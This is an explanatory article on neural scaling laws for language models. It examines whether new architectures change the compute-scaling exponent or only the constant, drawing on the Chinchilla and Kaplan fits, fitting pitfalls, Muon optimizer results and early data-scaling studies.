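# Scaling-law exponents: whether better architectures change them or only shift the constant

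## What the exponent, the constant and the floor are

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that describes how a neural network's error falls as the network gets larger, trains on more data or uses more computation in training. In language models, the networks behind chatbots, the error falls roughly as a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. The exponent determines that fraction. The constant determines how high the whole curve lies, and the floor is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used.

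A better network design can lower the curve by a fixed factor, which changes the constant, or make it fall faster, which changes the exponent. Most published improvements appear to change only the constant, and researchers disagree about whether any design changes the exponent.

### Tokens, loss, parameters and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its text collection of about 16 billion words came to about 23 billion tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

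The loss is the average cross-entropy of these predictions on unseen text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about one in seven. The loss depends on how the vocabulary divides text into tokens, so losses from studies with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

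Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and N stands for how many there are. D is the number of training tokens. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes, and it follows from N and D by a simple count. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter about once and adds up the results, which makes roughly 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is about 6N operations per token, so

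C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this shortcut against a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The ratio between the two counts was between 0.99 and 1.10. Their own large model, Chinchilla, whose name is also used for the study, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

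### The architectures

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs on the tokens and the order in which it performs them. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and carries information from earlier tokens forward in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, processes all positions of a training text in parallel through a stack of layers that combine attention with feed-forward networks. In attention, each position collects information from earlier positions, with weights that the network computes afresh for each text. A mixture of experts is a network that routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Networks without such routing are called dense. For a mixture of experts, the N in the compute count is the number of parameters that a token passes through, which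 can be far smaller than the number stored.

### From model size and data to compute

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 Transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the loss of an ideal predictor, which equals the entropy of natural text, though whether a fitted E measures that is disputed. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

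For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. The floor, 1.69, is nearly nine tenths of that. The remaining quarter of a nat is the reducible loss, which follows the power laws, and the argument about exponents and constants concerns only this part.

The additive form is a convenience. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (January 2026) describes it as easy to interpret and useful for finding compute-optimal curves, but also reports that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support.

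A developer usually starts from a compute budget and has to divide it. With 6ND fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Replacing D by C/(6N) in the formula leaves N as the only unknown, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

In words, at the best split a model one per cent larger gains as much as training on one per cent fewer tokens loses. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). The parameter penalty falls as N^(−α), so along this path it falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty falls as D^(−β), and that works out to the same power of C. Two terms that shrink at the same rate add up to a single power law, the compute-optimal form:

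L(C) = E + A · C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The A in this formula is a new constant that combines the old A and B, the exponents and the factor 6. From here on, "the constant" means this A, and "the exponent" alone means γ.

The relation is equivalent to 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is smaller than both α and β. Hoffmann and colleagues' values give γ = 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70. If a new architecture raised α from 0.34 to 0.40 and left β at 0.28, γ would rise only to 0.165, and no increase in α could raise it above 0.28. When a study reports a higher parameter exponent, the compute exponent therefore improves by less than the parameter exponent does.

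Published values of γ vary widely. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) compare 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues with 0.178 for the Chinchilla data. The second value differs from 0.154 because it comes from a later refit of that data. They attribute most of the gap between 0.057 and 0.178 to how the two studies counted parameters, how large their models were and whether their fits included a floor.

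### The compute multiplier

A difference in loss of 0.02 nats may be trivial for a small model but equivalent to a large amount of compute for a large one, so researchers convert differences in loss into ratios of compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines the compute multiplier at a given loss as the compute the old architecture needs to reach that loss, divided by the compute the new one needs. Forecasters call the same ratio the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute, because a single number is enough only if the ratio is the same at every scale.

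A plot makes the difference visible. Put compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Taking logarithms of the compute-optimal form gives

log(L − E) = log A − γ · log C

which is a straight line that falls with slope γ. Now draw a horizontal line at some target loss. It meets the line of the better architecture first, at the smaller amount of compute, and the line of the old one further to the right. On a logarithmic axis the distance between the two crossings is the logarithm of the compute multiplier.

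If the new architecture has changed only the constant, the two lines are parallel and the distance between them is the same at every target loss. If it has raised the exponent, its line is steeper and the distance widens towards the right. The two lines cross further to the left, so a steeper architecture can be the worse one in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods that hurt performance in small tests might help in large ones, and that a laboratory that screens ideas with small tests would discard them.

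All this requires subtracting the floor, E, before taking logarithms. In a plot of total loss, both curves bend towards E and the gap between them in nats shrinks, even where the compute multiplier holds steady. Some descriptions of constant gains also confuse the constant with the floor. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a variant of attention, recent studies show that most modelling and optimization techniques shift only the offset E, not the exponent. Taken literally, this is a much bigger claim than a constant gain, which usually means a smaller A over an unchanged floor. An architecture with a lower E would eventually reach losses that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute, so its multiplier would grow without limit.

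A multiplier can also grow with compute without a change in the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, with N growing as C^0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the penalty for following the older advice if the Chinchilla formula is right. The penalty first shrinks with compute, then grows as the model becomes increasingly oversized for its data. The loss along that path is a sum of two different powers of compute, so it is not a straight line on the plot. Any gain whose multiplier grows with compute is called a scale-dependent improvement, and a higher exponent is the simplest case.

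### A worked example

Take an old architecture with γ = 0.10. A new one has the same exponent and floor, but its constant is 10% smaller. To match it, the old architecture needs enough extra compute to cut its own reducible loss by a factor of 0.9, so the multiplier m must satisfy m^(−0.10) = 0.9. That gives m = (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9, and since C has dropped out of the equation, the answer is the same at every scale. (With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 the same 10% cut would be worth a factor of 2.0. The flatter the curve, the more compute it takes to make up for a worse constant.)

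A second new architecture raises γ from 0.10 to 0.11, and its curve meets the old one at some amount of compute C0, where it offers no advantage. To match the new architecture trained with compute C, the old one needs compute C′ such that (C′/C0)^0.10 = (C/C0)^0.11, so the multiplier C′/C is (C/C0)^0.1.

| Compute of the new model, relative to C0 | Multiplier from a 10% smaller constant | Multiplier from raising γ from 0.10 to 0.11 |
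|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

These figures are indexed by the new model's compute. Chen and colleagues index their plots by the old model's compute, which would make the growing multipliers somewhat lower, at 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5. Either convention is legitimate, but a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each uses.

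The smaller constant gives the lower loss until compute reaches about 38,000 times C0, where the higher exponent overtakes it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace budgets would take about seven and a half years to grow that much. After the crossing, the advantage of the higher exponent keeps growing for as long as budgets do. Each halving of the reducible loss takes 1,024 times the compute when γ is 0.10, and about 545 times when it is 0.11.

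### The question, and why it matters

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that future models and training methods should try to raise the fitted exponents. Researchers still disagree about whether architecture can do this. Chen and colleagues describe it as conventional wisdom that architectural changes generally affect only the constants, but in their experiments, Transformers that gain layers partway through training follow a steeper curve. Liu and Gore (2026), however, argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic features of current language models fix α and β at 1/3 each, and hence γ at 1/6, while the details of architecture and data change only the coefficients. Their position paper presents this as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

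A constant gain can still be valuable. Chen and colleagues cite Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), which two other groups found to improve compute efficiency by about 40% across scales. A developer who adopts Muon keeps that gain as the compute budget grows, but the gain doesn't get larger, and improving efficiency further requires another discovery.

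The benefit of a better exponent grows whenever compute increases, even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such scale-dependent improvements have favoured developers with large budgets, and that smaller developers saw much slower progress from the same inventions. If these improvements account for most of the past gains in training efficiency, algorithmic progress would also slow if compute stopped growing.

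## How fitting choices change a measured exponent

The exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues is 0.154 (0.155 with unrounded constants), nearly three times the 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues, even though the two groups' Transformers differed only in details, such as how they encode each token's position. Anything that can produce such a large difference between two studies of one architecture can also produce a difference between the exponents measured for two architectures.

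Their advice on model size conflicts because they reported different values for a second exponent, the allocation exponent a in C^a. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues about 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 because their small models had trained with too large a batch (the amount of text the network processes before each update to its parameters). Most later investigation of the discrepancy concerns a, but the same errors also affect γ.

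### Uncounted parameters and poorly trained small models

A Transformer begins with an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and ends with an output layer that computes a score for every token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N, and therefore out of C. This hardly matters in a large model, but in a small one the embeddings can outnumber all the other parameters. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to Hoffmann's model shapes that gives 4.7 million embedding parameters for a network with 1 million other parameters, and only about 54 million for a network with 1.5 billion.

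Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on the narrow count, which excludes embeddings. That is a two-million-fold range, but with embeddings included, the same formula makes it about 3,600-fold. The narrow count stretches the model-size axis, mostly at its lower end, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. To check this, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 model sizes across Kaplan's range, then analysed them with Kaplan's count. The true a was 0.46 or 0.51, depending on which published constants they used, and the analysis returned 0.74 and 0.78. Five tiny real models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

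In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked at a scale closer to Kaplan's. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs, and corrected Kaplan's procedure step by step on two text datasets.

| Procedure | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
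| Output layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer makes the largest difference. Leaving it out hides 94% of the smallest model's parameters and 8% of the largest model's. (Porian and colleagues still exclude the input table, since looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic. Pearce and Song recommend counting everything.)

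Warmup is the first stretch of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed warmup at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many of their small models would ideally have finished training before then. These models needed extra tokens to get through warmup, which made the optimal number of tokens look too high at small compute budgets. As the budget increased, the optimal number of tokens therefore appeared to grow too slowly and the optimal model size too quickly. The batch size caused a similar problem because, at half a million tokens per step, a compute-optimal small model gets only a few hundred steps.

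Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected that Kaplan's schedule for lowering the learning rate did not match the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching the two lowered the exponent *a* only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final procedure reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

Explanations based on the data can fail in the same way. The AI laboratory DeepSeek measured an exponent a of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the value to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek trained on some of the text more than once.

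### The missing floor

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of total loss, without subtracting a floor. If reducible loss really follows a power law with exponent γ, the slope of that line is

γ · (L − E)/L

which is smaller than γ and shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. With Hoffmann's constants the slope is 0.067 at a loss of 3 nats and 0.020 at Chinchilla's 1.94. A single "exponent" for total loss therefore depends on where along the curve the experimenter happened to measure.

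Pearce and Song also applied Kaplan's version of this fit to their artificial curves. Curves built with a γ of 0.155 gave 0.066, and curves built with 0.178 gave 0.069. Both values are close to Kaplan's 0.057, so using this version of the fit removes most of the threefold difference.

The loss curves of Porian and colleagues suggest that including a loss floor in the fit accounts for much of the difference in exponents. Their first and last procedures gave almost the same curve of loss against compute, because in the first, the extra loss from bad training happened to cancel the effect of the uncounted compute. Yet when they fitted the last curve with a floor, they got an exponent of about 0.1, twice Kaplan's.

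### One set of runs, two fits

A later fit to the same experiments raised the estimate of γ from 0.155 to 0.178. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of Hoffmann's data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers, and fitted the Chinchilla formula again. α barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.348, but β rose from 0.285 to 0.366 and the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

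The cause was a setting in Hoffmann's fitting program, which averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them and so stopped before finding the best fit. One of the lead authors has confirmed this. The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had fewer than 500. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

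The refit is itself uncertain, since the colour scale gives each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, but it resolves a contradiction in the original paper. The published constants imply that the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size is about 70 tokens per parameter, yet Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other methods of analysis. The new constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up when the analysis changes. That advice seems to depend less on fitting choices than the slope of the loss does.

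### The spread for ordinary Transformers

All the fits in the table below subtract a floor and describe ordinary dense Transformers. The range for Porian and colleagues comes from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Study | γ | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.092 to 0.106 | 1,900 to 690 times |
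| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

Gundlach and colleagues point out that they used the same tokenizer as Porian and colleagues and only slightly different data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used another tokenizer and other data. The studies also differ in model size, with up to 16 billion parameters in Hoffmann's, 901 million in Porian's and 29 million in Gundlach's. None of the studies above cleanly separates the effects of these differences.

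The error bars don't capture the effect of these choices. Gundlach's 95% confidence interval on each exponent is at most ±0.001, while the gap to Hoffmann's value is 0.06. The interval measures how closely the points in one experiment fit the line, and Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the floor and the data to be larger sources of error. Whether an exponent of 0.12 for a new architecture looks excellent or poor would therefore depend on whether it was compared with Gundlach's Transformers or Hoffmann's. Exponents are comparable only within one study, where the same people train both architectures on the same data and count compute in the same way.

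### How a fair-looking comparison can still go wrong

Staying within one study removes many of these differences, but not all of them. Suppose the researchers assume a floor E′ when the true one is E. The slope they measure is

γ · (L − E)/(L − E′)

If the assumed floor is too high, the fitted line is too steep, and the error grows as the loss falls. The effect is modest for small models. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a floor of 1.9, tried values from 1.6 to 2.2, and found that their exponents changed little. This makes sense because much of their comparison is at losses above 4 nats. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, however, moving the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 would double the slope.

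A wrong floor distorts the measured exponent more for the better architecture, because its loss is closer to the floor. Suppose two architectures share a γ of 0.15 and a true floor of 1.69 nats, and at some budget their losses are 2.2 and 2.3 nats. With an assumed floor of 1.82, their slopes appear to be 0.201 and 0.191, so a gain in the constant alone looks like a better exponent.

A given error changes the fitted exponent less when the models span a wider range of compute. If the smallest models in a ladder have a reducible loss 5% too high, a line drawn between the two ends of a tenfold range is too steep by about 0.02. Over a thousandfold range, the error is 0.007. For a typical exponent of 0.1, the first error could be mistaken for a large discovery, and the second is still not negligible.

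A close fit inside the fitted range is weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on a collection of runs called Farseer. The Chinchilla formula explains 99.5% of the variation in the runs used for fitting, but its error on the most distant extrapolations is about three times its error on runs inside the range.

Tuning some model sizes better than others can make the scaling curve too steep or too flat. Porian and colleagues found that shortening warmup and tuning the optimizer each improved the loss by up to half a nat at small budgets, but made little difference at large ones. Skipping these steps steepens the curve, so a new architecture with badly trained small models can seem to scale unusually well. Tuning carefully on small models and reusing the same settings on large ones flattens the curve. Porian and colleagues also found that a power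 law with a floor extrapolated well only for their tuned runs. They take a predictable trend as a sign that the settings are near their best.

### Muon and the scaling of hyperparameters

The optimizer Muon is an example of the second kind of mistake. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon processes a whole matrix of parameters at once. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects several conflicting results, including the 40% gain that Chen and colleagues cite. One group found that Muon was consistently twice as efficient as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another found that it was at most 1.4 times as efficient, falling to 1.1 times for models of 1.2 billion parameters.

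A shrinking multiplier means a lower exponent. If the multiplier fell from 1.4 to 1.1 over a fiftyfold increase in compute, and AdamW had a γ of 0.100, Muon's would be about 0.094. Someone who saw only that experiment would reasonably conclude that Muon scales worse.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the main cause is hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it again at every size would take too much compute. They derived rules for adjusting it so that each training step changes every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. They also reduced weight decay, which shrinks the parameters towards zero, in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, kept an advantage of about 1.4 over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.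 Without them, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew.

Small errors are enough to do this because the loss curve is flat. Qiu and colleagues calculate that, with an exponent of 0.05 for total loss, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. A learning rate slightly off its best value in the largest model can therefore eliminate Muon's whole advantage. Their result is good evidence that the decline seen elsewhere can come from the settings, but weaker evidence that the two exponents are exactly equal, since the model sizes span only a factor of seven.

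### More tokens per parameter

Some departures from the ideal procedure shift the constant but leave the exponent about the same. One is over-training, which means training a model on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number. Developers often do this because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They used from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, where about 20 is optimal. They then plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes, with a separate line for each ratio. For ratios of 20 and above, the lines were nearly parallel, which means their exponents were about the same.

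The Chinchilla formula predicts this. Since D = MN and C = 6ND, model size is N = √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). Gadre and colleagues assume that α and β are equal, in which case γ = α/2, and substituting gives

L = E + (a·M^γ + b·M^(−γ)) · C^(−γ)

where a and b are constants (this a is not the allocation exponent). M appears only in the bracket, which multiplies the power law. If α and β differ, the same holds for models trained at a fixed multiple of the optimal ratio. With a γ of 0.178, training at 32 times the optimal ratio raises reducible loss by about 20%, and making up for that takes about 2.7 times the compute at any scale.

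Gadre and colleagues tested the formula well outside the range they had fitted, using five small models to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as training the five small ones combined. However, they tuned their settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so the heavily over-trained models may not have reached their best loss.

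The lines stay parallel only if M stays fixed along each one. But in many ladders, every model is trained on the same number of tokens, so M falls as the models grow. The data penalty B/D^β is then the same for every model and becomes part of the fitted floor, so the fitted slope reflects α instead of γ.

### What a sound exponent claim needs

Published studies often leave out the details a reader would need to check for such problems. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 describe how they fitted their curves. Fifteen don't explain how they counted parameters or compute, and only 13 include models above 2 billion parameters. A convincing claim that one architecture has a better exponent than another needs at least the following:

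- separate tuning for each architecture, at more than one size, with a stated rule for setting the hyperparameters of models too large to tune;
- a wide range of compute, preferably a thousandfold or more;
- a stated treatment of the floor, including whether the architectures share one and how the exponents change under other plausible values;
- a prediction for a run well beyond the fitted range, and the result of that run.

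## Early comparisons in which only the constant moved

The view that a better architecture changes only the constant goes back to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), in which Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how fast the error of several kinds of network fell as the training data grew. They concluded that better models lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. A 2022 study of machine translation reached much the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues cite both papers for the constant-only view. A result from Kaplan and colleagues on the shape of Transformers also supports this view.

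### Four tasks, measured by the amount of data

Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they divided the training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out examples, and in most cases for the best learning rate and batch size too. They fitted a power law without a floor to the learning curve formed by these best results. The exponent therefore measures how quickly error falls with more data when model size can also increase. It corresponds most closely to β in the Chinchilla formula, not to γ.

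| Task | Networks | Optimizer | Training data | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | LSTM with attention | Adam | up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | LSTMs; recurrent highway network | SGD | 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset | 0.066; 0.070 |
| Predicting the next character | recurrent highway network | SGD; Adam | 0.01% to 4% of the same | 0.094; 0.095 |
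| Image classification | ResNets of 10 to 200 layers | Nesterov momentum | 1 to 800 images per class | 0.309 (error rate); 0.350 (cross-entropy) |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2; attention-based model | Adam | up to 11,940 hours | 0.299; 0.296 |

Only the word prediction and speech experiments compared architectures. The translation and image experiments each used one family of networks, so they show that the error follows a power law but not whether that law would differ for another architecture.

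The word-prediction task compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with a recurrent highway network, which also reads a text one word at a time but passes its memory through several transformations (here five) at each word. The curves were nearly parallel over a 400-fold range of data, and the four-layer LSTM was about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one. Hestness and colleagues give a joint exponent of 0.0656, to within 1%, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 4.4%.

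Their appendix, however, lists 0.070 for the highway network, so the two exponents are the same only to within several per cent. Over a 400-fold range, the difference between 0.066 and 0.070 changes the loss by only 2.4%, which could be noise. If the difference is real, the extra data an LSTM needs to match the highway network grows by about 40% over the same range.

For character prediction, they trained the same network with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, and with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which uses one learning rate for all parameters. The exponents were nearly the same, 0.0936 and 0.0954, but Adam's losses were about 5% lower. With exponents this small, lowering the loss by 5% through data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data.

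The two speech networks differed more. Deep Speech 2 combines convolutions, which detect local patterns in the sound, with LSTM layers, while the other network uses attention to match sounds to letters. Their exponents were almost equal, although Deep Speech 2 did worse than its trend predicted on the largest datasets. Hestness and colleagues generally treated such departures as a sign of poor tuning. In word prediction, they tuned the largest runs more thoroughly, and the results then fell on the trend line or just above it. This is a sensible way to train networks, but it weakens the evidence for the power law, because the researchers used the expected line to decide when to keep tuning.

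### Three regions, and a slope that theory had not predicted

Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. Their image networks chose among 1,000 classes, and with fewer than about 25 images per class the loss stayed near 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000. With more data, the error falls as a power law. Eventually the curve should flatten at an irreducible error caused by randomness in the data and mislabelled examples. They saw this last region only in toy problems.

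Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 for the middle region. The 0.5 comes from averaging. For example, the typical error in estimating a coin's bias by counting heads shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so quadrupling the flips halves the error. The measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35 for most tasks. At an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss would take about 36,000 times the data.

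To get closer to the theorists' assumptions, Hestness and colleagues also trained translation networks of fixed size and included a plateau in the fit. The exponent was 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. When they let the network grow with the data and fitted a plain power law, the exponent fell to 0.128. The architecture and task were the same, so the change in experimental design alone more than halved the exponent.

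Since the exponent differed far more between tasks than between networks, they suggested that it probably depends on the task or the data distribution, an idea that several later theories develop. They had not yet found anything that changed the exponent, but they did not rule out a better one. They wrote that improving it could bring immense gains in language modelling, and that methods of selecting or augmenting data were a good place to look.

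### Translation architectures and noisy text

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, ran a similar test with Transformers and over a hundred times as much translation data. (NMT stands for neural machine translation.) They trained English-to-German models on ten datasets, from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs. A translation model usually has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. They compared three designs of about 300 million parameters each: a Transformer with both parts, a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, and a Transformer with only a decoder, which also learns to predict the source sentence. They fitted each curve with

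L(D) = k · (1/D + s)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the data exponent, k is a constant and s reflects the limited capacity of the model. With little data, 1/D dominates and the loss falls as D^(−p). Once D is well above 1/s, the size of the model becomes the bottleneck and the curve levels off.

A shared exponent p of 0.285 fitted all three designs well. The constant k was 1.82 for the decoder-only model, 1.97 for the full Transformer and 2.01 for the hybrid. As long as data is the bottleneck, the hybrid therefore needs about 8% more data than the full Transformer to reach any given loss. The decoder-only model has the lowest k but the highest s, so even with the same exponent, its fitted loss is lower than the full Transformer's only up to roughly 10 million pairs. Bansal and colleagues also varied the encoder and decoder between 2 and 28 layers, and found that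 one k and one p fitted all five shapes, with only s changing.

They then held the architecture fixed and changed the quality of the text. Two methods of filtering a noisy web collection left p at about 0.28 and lowered k. By their formula, matching the better filter would take about 1.8 times as much unfiltered text while data is the bottleneck. Random errors, such as altered characters and deleted words, also did not change p, but they raised k and left the model with a higher loss even on the largest datasets, so more data could not fully make up for them.

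The exception was back-translation, in which a second model translates genuine German sentences into English and the English-to-German model trains on the resulting pairs. The exponent was just under 0.20, compared with 0.27 for human translations. Larger back-translation models improved k and s but not the exponent. Bansal and colleagues distinguish random errors, which enough data can in principle average out, from a translation model's systematic errors, which recur in every sentence of a given kind. The lower exponent also shows that their experiment could detect a change of this size.

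### Width and depth

Kaplan and colleagues tested a narrower architectural change, varying the depth and width of a Transformer while keeping its non-embedding parameter count, N, nearly fixed. That count is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, so a model with fewer layers needs wider ones. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They concluded that the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on loss.

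With their own exponent of 0.057 for total loss, however, a 3% difference in loss corresponds to about 1.7 times the compute. A comparison at one size also can't show whether the gap widens as models grow. The evidence on slope comes from a second experiment, in which they trained models of many depths and sizes to near convergence. The losses fell on a single line when plotted against N, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. This line, too, depends on leaving embedding parameters out of N. When they included those parameters, loss appeared to depend strongly on the number of layers.

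Later papers report conflicting results on model shape. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that, with 1.01 billion non-embedding parameters and equal compute, a 36-layer model is consistently better than a 9-layer one. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports that near 7 billion parameters, a 64-layer model has a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer one. These results could both be true if the best depth lies in between. Neither comparison measures an exponent, but *The Depth Delusion* also fits a law in which the best width grows much faster with compute than the best depth. If that is right, a series of models scaled up with fixed proportions moves further from the best shape as the models grow, and its measured slope is too shallow. The law explains 92% of the variation across 30 models, which is a loose fit for this field.

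### What the early results rule out

These experiments are good evidence that the data exponent does not change much when researchers swap one recurrent network for another, replace a Transformer's decoder with an LSTM, or filter the text. They are much weaker evidence about the compute exponent γ, which also depends on how loss falls with model size. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had already noted that the 2017 results could not be used to predict the performance of a specified model.

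The measurements from 2017 show how much this can matter. Hestness and colleagues also recorded how fast the best model size grew with the data, and here the networks did differ. It grew as D^0.69 for the two-layer LSTM and D^0.78 for the four-layer one. In character prediction it grew as D^0.78 with SGD and D^0.92 with Adam. If the cost of training is proportional to model size times data, and the number of passes over the data stays the same, loss falls with compute at a rate of

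data exponent / (1 + size exponent)

The compute exponent works out to 0.053 for SGD and 0.050 for Adam, although Adam has the slightly higher data exponent. Neither figure is a proper estimate of γ, because these models were the best for their data, not for their compute. In translation, *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that enlarging the encoder affects the loss differently from enlarging the decoder, but Bansal and colleagues found the same data exponent for all the model shapes they tested.

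The data exponents are also imprecise. Bansal and colleagues found that loss varied by up to 2% between repeated runs on small datasets, and calculated that this much noise gives the fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two independent exponents then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so only a gap of roughly 0.06, a fifth of the exponent, would stand out. An architecture with a 10% higher exponent would double its advantage in data over a thousandfold range of dataset sizes, yet a difference that small could easily have gone undetected in this experiment. Tuning had an effect of similar size. When they chose the best dropout (a setting that limits overfitting) for each dataset instead of using one value for all, the exponent moved from 0.27 to 0.23, a change they call relatively minor.

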